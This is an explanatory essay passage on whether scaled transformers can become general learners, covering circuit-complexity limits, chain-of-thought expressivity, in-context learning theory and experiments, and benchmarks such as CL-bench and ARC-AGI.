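Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, combines several of these objections. In Fast Company's *The AI industry’s massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, he says that scale is not enough without the right algorithms, and that a transformer starts every conversation with the same weights. His own project, OpenCog Hyperon, is designed to let neural networks, logical reasoning and program search work on a shared store of knowledge. A transformer could be one component. Goertzel still thinks AGI could arrive within a few years, so people who doubt scaling do not always expect AGI to be far off. The best reply is that a language model with tools already combines several methods in working products, and no system of his design has matched those products.

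### The new laboratories

Several of these critics now have their own laboratories. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, a $1.03 billion venture focused on world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Papers from his circle in May 2026 gave mathematical support to JEPA's training target but also found that current models are brittle. AMI Labs says it is still doing research and has announced no products, according to *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. A competitor, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, has released Marble, a model that creates three-dimensional environments for users to explore, according to the same report. Oak Lab plans to start with a handful of people, and its main published basis is a method for continual learning that Sutton's group described in *Nature* before the company existed. Sutskever's Safe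 Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, when he was still keeping its central ideas secret. Chollet co-founded Ndea in 2025 to combine program search with deep learning. Javed argues that the large companies can't easily pursue such approaches, because results would get worse before they got better and the companies have products to sell. None of the new laboratories has yet shown a system that rivals the leading transformers across a wide range of tasks.

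### Five questions of fact

These critics and the people who expect scale to be enough disagree on five questions. What can a transformer compute, and how much of that can training teach it? When a model improves from examples in its context, is it learning something new or only selecting from abilities it already has? How much experience does it need to master an unfamiliar task, compared with a person? Can it keep what it learns for months or years without losing older abilities? And would a different architecture learn better from the same data and computation, or does the choice matter little at large scale?

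## What a transformer can compute and what it can be trained to do

For scale to be enough, transformers must be able to carry out whatever procedures a general learner needs, and training must be able to find those procedures. The case made by critics such as Marcus and Chollet holds if training keeps finding shortcuts that work on familiar inputs but fail on others, and more data doesn't fix this. It would hold even if transformers could carry out every procedure needed.

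When either side says that a transformer "can" do something, they may mean one of three things. With addition, for example, they may mean that some setting of the weights adds any two numbers correctly, that training on examples leads to such a setting, or that a model that has learned the right method applies it without error, even to numbers with a thousand digits. Theorems have answered much of the question about possible weights, but the other two questions need experiments.

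### The limit on a single pass

Suppose someone hides five different objects under five cups and then swaps pairs of cups, one pair after another. The final arrangement is

$$s_N=a_N\circ\cdots\circ a_2\circ a_1\circ s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the starting arrangement, $a_1$ is the first swap, $a_2$ is the second, and so on. An observer only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements is the current one and update it after each swap. The order matters, though. If a coin starts under the left of three cups, swapping left with middle and then middle with right takes it to the right-hand end. The same two swaps in the opposite order leave it in the middle.

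A transformer that has to answer immediately can't work through the swaps one by one, because it has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for ten. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) works out how much this restricts transformers by comparing them with circuits of logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between its input and its output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates whose depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

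Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve a problem exactly in one pass only if the problem lies in TC⁰. They assumed "log precision", meaning that for an input of *n* tokens, each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. This is realistic, since log₂ of a million is about 20 and real models use 16 or 32 bits. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

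*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines how such proofs work. One builds a small circuit for each part of a layer and joins the circuits. The circuit needs threshold gates because attention averages over all *n* positions. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has a fixed depth.

TC⁰ includes tasks such as adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers. It also includes the cup game with two cups, because the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, and a circuit can count all the swaps at once. More elaborate counting works for three or four cups but fails for five, because of the same property of five-object shuffles that rules out a general formula for fifth-degree equations.

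Nobody has proved that every other fixed-depth method fails. The mathematician David Barrington showed in 1989 that the five-cup problem is one of the hardest in a class called NC¹, whose circuits use two-input gates but can grow in depth with the logarithm of the input's length. If a TC⁰ circuit could track five cups, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, and the claim that transformers can't track the cups in one pass depends on that conjecture.

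The conjecture was apparently still open in early December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open whether TC⁰ equals the much larger class P. A proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ would have settled that question. In mid-November, Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, still called the claim that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ a standard conjecture. ECCC (2026), an online archive for complexity theory, listed no report for October or November whose title announces a separation of the two classes.

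The field is moving fast enough that this could change. OpenAI's November paper on matrix multiplication also contains a proof that circuits for detecting duplicates in a list must grow faster than the list. Researchers had sought such a bound since the early 1970s, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). The proof doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a fixed-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing every pair at once.

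If the conjecture is true, transformers that have to answer in one pass do very badly on long random shuffles. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) calculates that their best possible score is one correct answer in 60. A fixed-depth circuit can compute whether the combined shuffle is odd or even, which eliminates 60 of the 120 arrangements, but it can do no better than chance among the rest.

But the theorem applies only to inputs above some length, which it does not give. One can track the cups by combining neighbouring pairs of swaps into single shuffles, then combining those in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one at a time. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, proves that a transformer can do this kind of tracking if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If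 each round took three layers (an invented figure), a network with 60 layers could in principle handle a million swaps. The limit on a single pass is therefore a poor explanation for failures on short inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal think the limit comes from parallelism, the property that made transformers so successful. An architecture that can process a whole text at once during training can't also perform a long chain of dependent steps, and they expect the same limit in any equally parallel design. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limit might help learning by reducing the number of wrong rules a model could learn.

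### What written steps add

Before answering, a reasoning model can write down the arrangement after the first swap, use that text as input for the second, and continue to the end, so that each pass handles only one swap. These written steps are usually called a "chain of thought". The 2022 theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the model never reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal study it in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The results of this and related work, which Kolaitis and Sengupta list, depend on how the number of steps grows with the input length *n*.

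| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | The five-cup problem and others like it, but nothing that needs more than about *n*² time |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a power of *n* |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

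Some of these results assume an idealized form of attention that averages only the positions with the highest score. Writing log *n* steps, or about ten for a thousand swaps, does not expand the class of problems a transformer can solve. A thousand steps are enough to track the cups.

Theorists prove the stronger results by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells, and at each step it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there and moves one cell left or right. The transformer writes one token per step to record the symbol and the move, but it has no tape, so it has to work out what the machine would read next. It adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there, a task attention does well. For example,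 after moving right, right and left, the head is back where it was at the second step, so the transformer looks up the symbol written at that step.

Extra tokens alone don't provide this help. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, considers a model that adds meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The filler lets the network do more computation in parallel, but the model still can't solve anything outside TC⁰. If the network also repeats its layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve a larger class of problems that includes the cups. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) also found that depth and numerical precision are the main factors in what padded transformers can compute. A model designed to repeat its layers could therefore do its sequential work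 internally, with no readable steps.

### Turing completeness

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. Defenders of transformers sometimes cite Turing completeness as evidence that the design is fully general. The early proofs that transformers are Turing complete, by Pérez and others, needed strong assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that these proofs allowed the network's numbers infinite precision and its feed-forward parts unlimited power, so that a single number could hold a Turing machine's whole tape.

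*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) avoids these assumptions and uses a real model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model reads a stretch of text, adds symbols at the end, moves its window along and repeats. A Lag system, an old formalism for computation, works the same way, using a table of rules for what to add after each combination of symbols. The paper proves that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can imitate any computer, and gives a prompt that got Gemini to apply every rule correctly. Since Gemini always chose its most probable token, checking each rule once was enough. The text serves as the memory, so it has to be able to grow without limit, and the model has to keep running for as long as the computation takes.

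This is weak evidence that transformers are general learners, because being able to run any program is different from finding the right one. Hassabis's comparison of the brain with a Turing machine guarantees little for the same reason. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on, is also Turing complete, but it does not learn. In the Gemini demonstration, the researchers supplied all 2,027 rules. The result does answer the objection that a transformer with written steps is too simple a machine to run a general learning procedure.

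### What training finds

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It lies in TC⁰, so the theory allows a transformer to solve it at any length, but training often produces one that can't. In 2022 Delétang and co-authors trained more than 20,000 networks of various designs on 15 problems, with inputs of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on inputs of up to 500. On the longer inputs, transformers did little better than chance at parity, while simple recurrent networks solved it. The problems came from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognize them. At the harder levels, only networks with a built-in stack or tape handled longer inputs, even though others fitted the training data perfectly.

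Small transformers still behave this way in newer experiments. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), which promotes a rival method, trained them on parity and on shuffles of three and five objects. On parity and the three-object shuffles, they got at most three strings in a thousand completely right beyond the training length, whereas an older recurrent design stayed exact. On the five-object shuffles, they got at most 14.4 percent of 40-step strings right, even though that length was within the training range. A looped version, which ran its layers more often for longer strings, did no better. So extra sequential computation is not enough if training doesn't find a way to use it.

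The trained networks had evidently learned shortcuts. Separate rules for particular lengths can fit strings of up to 40 symbols, much as a memorized table of sums can replace a method of addition. Whether a transformer learns the general rule seems to depend on how easily it can express that rule. In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on if a short program, built from operations that transformers perform easily, solves the task at every length.

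In 999 + 1 = 1,000, for example, the first digit of the answer depends on a carry that starts at the far right. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the whole chain of carries before writing the first digit. If it writes the last digit first, each step needs only two digits and one carry. Zhou and colleagues found that this order, together with markers showing which digits belong together, greatly improved addition on longer numbers. The result is more encouraging for addition than for general learning, because the researchers had to know how addition works to choose the helpful format.

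The theory does predict some results of training. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the depth transformers needed to learn certain tracking tasks closely matched the depth the proofs require. Designers can also change the network. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) adds a component, containing 7 percent of the network's weights, that feeds internal information back into the computation, and reports better results than standard transformers on five-object shuffles.

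Much larger models pretrained on text can fail at the same task when they don't write intermediate steps. Lee gave Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, two shuffles of five items and asked for the result of combining them. Without visible reasoning, the model was right 3 times in 100 and typically copied the second shuffle. The theory doesn't explain this failure, since combining two shuffles takes very little depth. When the model wrote intermediate steps, it was right 96 times in 100.

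### Reliability over many steps

With written steps, the same model was right every time on runs of 8, 16 and 32 shuffles. It gave the correct final arrangement in 24 of 25 runs of 64. It got every step right in only 6 of 8 runs of 128 and 1 of 4 runs of 256, so a model with a correct method can still lose track of which step it is on.

A well-known dispute turned on this point. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested models on puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

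$$T(n)=2\,T(n-1)+1=2^n-1$$

which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

The Apple researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, for example DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. On easy puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond some level of difficulty, both scored zero. They concluded that reasoning only delays this collapse, which comes from the same basic limits in both kinds of model.

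A collapse of this kind can happen without a sudden loss of ability, because the number of moves doubles with each disc. By LeCun's formula for uncorrected errors, a model that makes each move correctly 99.9 percent of the time would solve seven discs 88 percent of the time, ten discs 36 percent, and twelve discs less than 2 percent. The Apple researchers also found that giving the models the solution procedure didn't help. That would make sense if the models could already produce the procedure, which appears in many programming textbooks, and failed only in carrying it out.

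*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and models had to list every move within an output limit. If a move takes ten tokens, a Tower of Hanoi with fifteen discs needs about 330,000, more than those models could write. The output limit is a fair criticism of the hardest cases, but it can't explain failures at ten discs, which would need only about 10,000 tokens. The *Comment* also notes that a long solution isn't necessarily difficult, and recommends accepting answers in other forms.

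One such form is a program. A few lines of code can print the moves for any number of discs, and a model with a code tool can write and run that code. But success with the tool doesn't show that the network can carry out a thousand steps itself, which is what the Apple researchers were testing.

Some newer models can do that, at least on a similar task. In November 2026, Lee gave ten models five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps among five people. The task is equivalent to the cup problem and takes about as many steps as the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs. The models had to say where everyone ended up and were told not to use code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none. Sonnet wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning per swap. Five documents are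 a small sample, but a model that averaged one uncorrected error per 1,000 swaps would get all five right less than 1 percent of the time. The collapse that Apple's researchers saw at similar lengths was therefore not a permanent limit of the design.

Lee's company is developing a way to avoid such long reasoning. The model only lists who swaps with whom, and an ordinary program keeps track of the rooms. Lee tested seven models on the longest documents, both alone and with the program. Five failed or made mistakes alone, but all seven solved every document with the program, and Sonnet's time fell from 136 seconds to 10. The program never makes an error of its own, but it can't correct the model's. In one run of 43,687 events with a much smaller model, a single misreading at event 278 left every later state wrong.

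The room swaps were also unusually easy to read, since each was a numbered line in a fixed format that a simple text-matching rule could handle. Lee tried another model on 500 free-form comments from software issue trackers. In 68.8 percent of cases, it identified the value that the tracker recorded, only somewhat better than the 61.0 percent from guessing by frequency. The letters and notes in a claims office look more like those comments than the numbered lines.

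## Whether learning from the context is real learning

Suppose a model with frozen weights is given the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, then the input 3. It may well output 6, and it could do so in two ways. It might run a learning procedure on the examples, such as fitting a line through them. Or its weights might already encode the rule "multiply by 2" from training, and it might use the examples only to identify which rule applies.

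The two kinds of model give different answers when the rule was missing from the training data. Suppose training covered only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4". A model that recognizes tasks would choose "multiply by 1", which fits the doubling examples better, and answer 3. More examples of doubling would make it more confident in the wrong rule. A model that fits lines would still answer 6. The insurer needs a model that fits lines, because no model's training data includes the insurer's local oddities.

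*Illusion or Algorithm?* notes that researchers still disagree about which description fits large language models. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the pretraining data are a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with frozen weights can pick up those tasks efficiently from examples. They concluded that such a model uses the examples more to identify the right task than to learn it. On this view, the model does with tasks what the earlier network did with its two coins, so a task that starts with zero probability stays there, however well it fits the examples.

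A model of this kind could still do some tasks that were absent from its training data. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that an agent can build a new task out of familiar parts. For example, a model that can translate Welsh and fill in tables can convert a Welsh repair bill into one insurer's private coding scheme by doing one after the other, even if no training text shows this conversion. Success at an unfamiliar task therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything new.

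### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known argument that learning from the context is real learning. Gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, moves the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the error. The paper showed that an attention layer can adjust a small model fitted to the examples in its context in the same way, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

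In the doubling example, the small model is *y* = *wx*, with a single number *w* to learn. Its error is half the sum of the squared mistakes, and one step of gradient descent with step size η (eta) changes *w* as follows:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)\,x_i$$

If *w* starts at 0, the mistakes are −2 and −4. Multiplying each by its input gives −2 and −8, which add up to −10. With a step size of 0.2, *w* becomes 2, and the prediction for 3 is 6.

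Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, gives the same answer. Let the inputs 1 and 2 be the keys, the outputs 2 and 4 the values, and the new input 3 the query. The scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and the sum of the values weighted by these scores is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. If the layer's weights also scale the result by 0.2, the output is 6. The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order:

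$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_{\text{new}}=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_{\text{new}})$$

Gradient descent, on the left, finds the slope and then applies it. Attention, on the right, never computes the slope. It compares the new input with each example and adds up the outputs accordingly. (In the original paper the error is an average over the examples, which only changes the size of the step.)

Von Oswald and colleagues proved that there are weights that make a linear attention layer perform a step of gradient descent on inputs of any length. When they trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, it learned nearly the weights they had worked out by hand, apart from a difference in scale. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer can't do better than one such step.

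The procedure works only on a narrow range of inputs because training fixes the step size. If the examples were 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same step size would take *w* from 0 to 4, and a second step would take it back to 0. In the experiments, the trained layer and real gradient descent got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also rescales the data at each step.

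Much less is certain about full transformers. Softmax would turn the scores 3 and 6 into shares of 0.05 and 0.95, so the output would be about 3.9, a weighted average of 2 and 4. Other parts of a network can compensate for this, and von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with softmax attention still resemble gradient descent, but less closely. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticizes this line of work for relying on linear attention and on tokens that already combine each input with its output. In small experiments, a network can learn to combine them itself by copying. But nobody has shown that a large language model runs gradient descent when it reads a claims manual, and a 2023 study by Shen and colleagues found significant differences between in-context learning and gradient descent in practical settings.

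A broader theorem doesn't depend on gradient descent. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, construct a transformer that can learn any function in a large class of fairly smooth ones from noisy examples. Its fixed weights supply a stock of simple building blocks, and its layers work out from the examples which few blocks to combine. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average squared error is at most

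$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}}+\frac{n}{L}+\frac{\log|\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon|}{n}$$

where *N* is the number of examples, *L* the number of layers and *n* roughly the width of the network. $|\mathcal{N}_\varepsilon|$ measures how varied the functions and inputs are. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts the first term from 0.1 to 0.01. The other two terms are small only if the network is wide and has many more layers than its width. Real transformers have the opposite shape, so the bound promises little about them. As with Turing completeness, the theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

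### How many tasks it takes

Experiments from 2022 and 2023 examined what networks actually learn through training. These older experiments used small networks that had never seen any text, which let the researchers control exactly which tasks each network had been trained on.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on sequences of input-output pairs. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and each output was a weighted sum of them, with new random coefficients for every sequence. After 20 examples of an unseen function, the transformer's error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. After 40 examples, it was 0.0006. Least squares, the best method for this problem, reduces the error to zero after 20.

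Memorized coefficients can't explain this result, because even the best match among the 32 million sets the network was trained on would have left an error of about 0.2. In another run, it was trained on only 10,000 sets and did about as well, although the best match would then have left an error of about 0.5. Garg and colleagues trained other transformers in the same way, and these learned small decision trees from 100 examples better than standard tree-learning methods did.

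Each of these networks was trained on the same family of functions that it later had to learn, so none was tested on a new kind of function. Garg and colleagues found that their network still performed fairly well under some changes, such as noise in the examples. The review *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites other work in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the distribution of prompts shifted. Their errors followed patterns in the training data, as one would expect from memorization. How well a transformer performs after a shift probably depends on the kind of shift.

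Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested the two views directly by varying the number of training tasks. They compared a transformer with two ideal methods. One knows the list of training tasks and gives each a weight according to how well it fits the examples:

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_i p_i w_i}{\sum_i p_i},\qquad p_i=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i x_j)^2\right)$$

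σ² is the amount of noise in the outputs, which was 0.25 in most of the experiments. In the doubling example with only "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 4" on the list, the squared errors add up to 5 for the first rule and 20 for the second. The first rule gets about ten trillion times as much weight, so the method predicts 3 for an input of 3. The other method, ridge regression, allows any slope but pulls it slightly towards zero. It gives *w* = 10/5.25 = 1.90 and predicts 5.7 for the same input. With two more examples, 3 → 6 and 4 → 8, the ridge regression slope rises to 1.98, while the method with the list stays at 1.

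The actual tasks had eight coefficients instead of one. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the method with the list, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it behaved more like ridge regression. The effect of training on more data from the same tasks changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, the extra data made the transformer behave more like the method with the list, while above it, the extra data made the transformer better at new tasks.

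Using the list would still have predicted the training data best, so the network became general by falling slightly short of its training objective. Raventós and colleagues also found that deeper or wider networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold, presumably because they had more room to store a list. So larger networks need more varied data to become learners, which counts against the expectation that size alone produces learning.

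In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues saw a similar change with images. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels in a different way and shuffled which label went with which digit. The transformer was given a series of labelled images and had to label the next one. When trained on few tasks, it memorized them all and did not improve with more examples. With more tasks, it did improve with examples, but only on tasks from training. Once there were at least 8,192 tasks and the network was large enough, it also improved on new scramblings and on other kinds of image.

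A rise in accuracy with more examples is therefore weak evidence of learning, since a network that only identifies known tasks shows it too. Accuracy on new material is better evidence. The figures below are for networks trained only on digits, except for the gradient descent column, which shows an ordinary network that updates its weights after each example. Guessing would score 10 percent.

| Images (percent correct after 99 examples) | Transformer | Gradient descent | Older recurrent network |
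|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 73.7 | 70.3 | 25.4 |
| Clothing | 62.2 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Japanese characters | 53.4 | 37.9 | 18.1 |
| Small colour photographs | 19.4 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| House numbers | 14.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

Given 99 examples, the transformer learned to sort images of clothing better than a network trained by gradient descent, even though the transformer's weights were frozen. It learned almost nothing about photographs, but gradient descent did no better with so few examples.

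Theorists have since tried to explain these results. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer pretrained on a mixture of regression tasks can adapt to the difficulty of a new task, even if that task differs in certain ways from the ones it was trained on. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a trade-off in choosing training data, between how well the model identifies the right known task and how well it handles tasks it has never seen.

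### Learning by trial and error

An agent has to find its own examples by acting. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many small tasks and recorded each program's actions and rewards from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from the record so far. Since the actions improve over each record, the transformer could predict them well only by learning how past rewards lead to better actions.

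In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares, knowing only its own position. Each attempt lasted 20 steps and started from the centre. With its weights frozen, the transformer explored, found the goal and then used that knowledge in later attempts. It also needed less experience than the programs it had learned from.

Another test used a slot machine with ten arms. In training, the odd-numbered arms were better 95 percent of the time, and in the test the even-numbered arms were better. The transformer adapted, which it could not have done if it had only learned to prefer odd arms. It also adapted better than a model trained directly by reinforcement learning. A transformer trained only on expert play did badly because its data showed skilled play but no examples of a player learning.

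This is close to the experiment Byrnes imagined, in which a frozen transformer has to imitate a network learning to play Breakout. Laskin and colleagues showed that a frozen transformer can imitate a learner, at least for a while. But their result does not resolve his doubt about long, open-ended learning, because finding a goal in a dark room requires remembering one location, whereas Byrnes had in mind a million updates that build new abilities on top of earlier ones.

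DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied a related approach to much richer tasks. Its agent, AdA, was trained by reinforcement learning in a huge range of computer-generated 3D worlds with different games and rules, some of which required experiments, tools or a division of labour. The agent could have several tries at a task. The world was reset after each try but the agent's memory was not, so it could do better by using the early tries to find out how the world worked. Language models have to do something similar in the unfamiliar games that ARC Prize now sets for them.

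### Tests on large language models

Nobody outside the companies knows everything a leading language model was trained on, so it is hard to be sure that a task is new to it. Researchers get around this by inventing tasks. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) gives the symbols in a small algebra new meanings in every sequence, so a network can't use what it learned about a particular symbol in training. Transformers trained this way learned to copy earlier answers and to infer that if *a* combined with *b* gives *c*, then *b* combined with *a* also gives *c*. They treated the symbols as variables, which Marcus thought simple networks could not do.

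*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested four language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, on nine tasks written in artificial symbols. The tasks included deciding whether a string had an even number of zeros and whether a list of moves led out of a maze. Each model made 1.89 million predictions, with up to 100 examples in the context. De Wynter counts a task as learned if the system's error stays low even when the test cases come from a different distribution than the examples.

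With the best type of prompt, the models averaged 94 percent on finding a pattern in a string, 61 percent on deciding whether one string was another reversed, and 16 percent on working out the balance of a vending machine. About one label in 20 was deliberately wrong, so a model that had learned the rule would score about 95. Accuracy was usually highest with 50 to 100 examples, many more than the handful people often associate with in-context learning. Accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. Asking the models to write out their steps gave the best results on four tasks, but it also made their accuracy fall the most when the test cases differed from the examples.

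In one variation, de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words. Given enough examples, the models did nearly as well as before. This suggests that they were getting the task from the examples, as a learner should when the instructions are gibberish. Changing the order of the examples also made little difference. The models' sensitivity to shifted test cases is stronger evidence of weakness, because it suggests that they had picked up regularities in the particular examples they saw and missed some of the underlying rule.

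De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one. That seems fair for these models, but the standard is strict. The conventional methods in the study, such as decision trees, also got worse on shifted data in every task but one, and few people would deny that they learn. The study did not include reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better but still be brittle.

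*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the insurer's situation. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that models could not have picked up in pretraining, such as the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language or the manual for an invented product. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on this knowledge. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 percent on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

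The successes are hard to explain as recognition of known tasks, because the necessary facts were only in the context. The low scores partly reflect strict marking, since a model must meet every requirement of a task, and tasks have 16.6 requirements on average. If the requirements were independent, a model that met each one 92 percent of the time would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. About a third of GPT-5.1's failed answers also had formatting errors, which have little to do with learning.

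Still, more than half of its failures involved ignoring something in the context, and more than 60 percent involved misapplying it. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its alternative plan left out the request for airspace clearance that the manual required.

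Models did worst when they had to discover a rule themselves, for example from measurements of electrons in a magnetic field, and solved about 12 percent of tasks of this kind. Most of the benchmark requires less discovery. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 percent of the required items it examined to the task or its context, and found that nearly three quarters were stated explicitly. So the models mostly failed to use what was written down, and twelve methods designed to help them brought only limited gains over supplying the whole context.

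These scores are old for this field. On 1 December 2026, AnotherWrapper's *Cl Bench* (2026), a price and performance index, listed only three models, led by Tencent's Hy3 with 23.8 percent. It did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so we can't yet tell from this benchmark how much better the strongest models have become at this. A separate leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, measures gains over a series of related tasks. A model that kept its earlier experience in the context ranked first, ahead of systems with separate memory tools.

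### Priors in people and in models

Defenders of in-context learning can reply that people also depend on what they already know. Because an employee knows what invoices and towing are, she can notice after three invoices that a garage bills for towing twice. She would learn little from three pages in an unknown script about an unknown trade. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that every learner similarly depends on prior knowledge or assumptions.

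Ridge regression is a form of Bayesian inference with a prior that gives some probability to every slope. In the regression experiments, the transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained on many tasks also had a prior, one much broader than a list of known tasks. Recognizing a task and learning one are therefore two ends of a scale, and a system's place on it depends on how many rules its prior allows. A frozen transformer's reliance on its training is not a good enough reason to deny that it learns.

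The reply doesn't establish that a language model's prior is as broad as a person's. The network that Kirsch and colleagues trained on digits could learn about clothing but hardly about photographs, and nobody has mapped such limits for a model trained on most of the public internet. People's priors also change as they learn. After a month of handling claims, the employee has a better idea of what a suspicious one looks like, which helps her learn from the next case. A frozen model starts every case with the same prior, except for whatever its context still holds.

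## Whether the models learn unfamiliar tasks quickly

Measuring how quickly a model learns something unfamiliar requires tasks that it couldn't have learned in training, and a way to track how much experience it uses on them. Few public tests have both. The longest record comes from the ARC-AGI series, which François Chollet started in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence.

### From grid puzzles to games

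Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid of each pair into the other, for example by filling every closed shape with red, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. According to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), people with no training could solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, while the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored 24 percent.

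Both tests are now nearly saturated. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, the winner of the latest competition, scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source software that runs offline.

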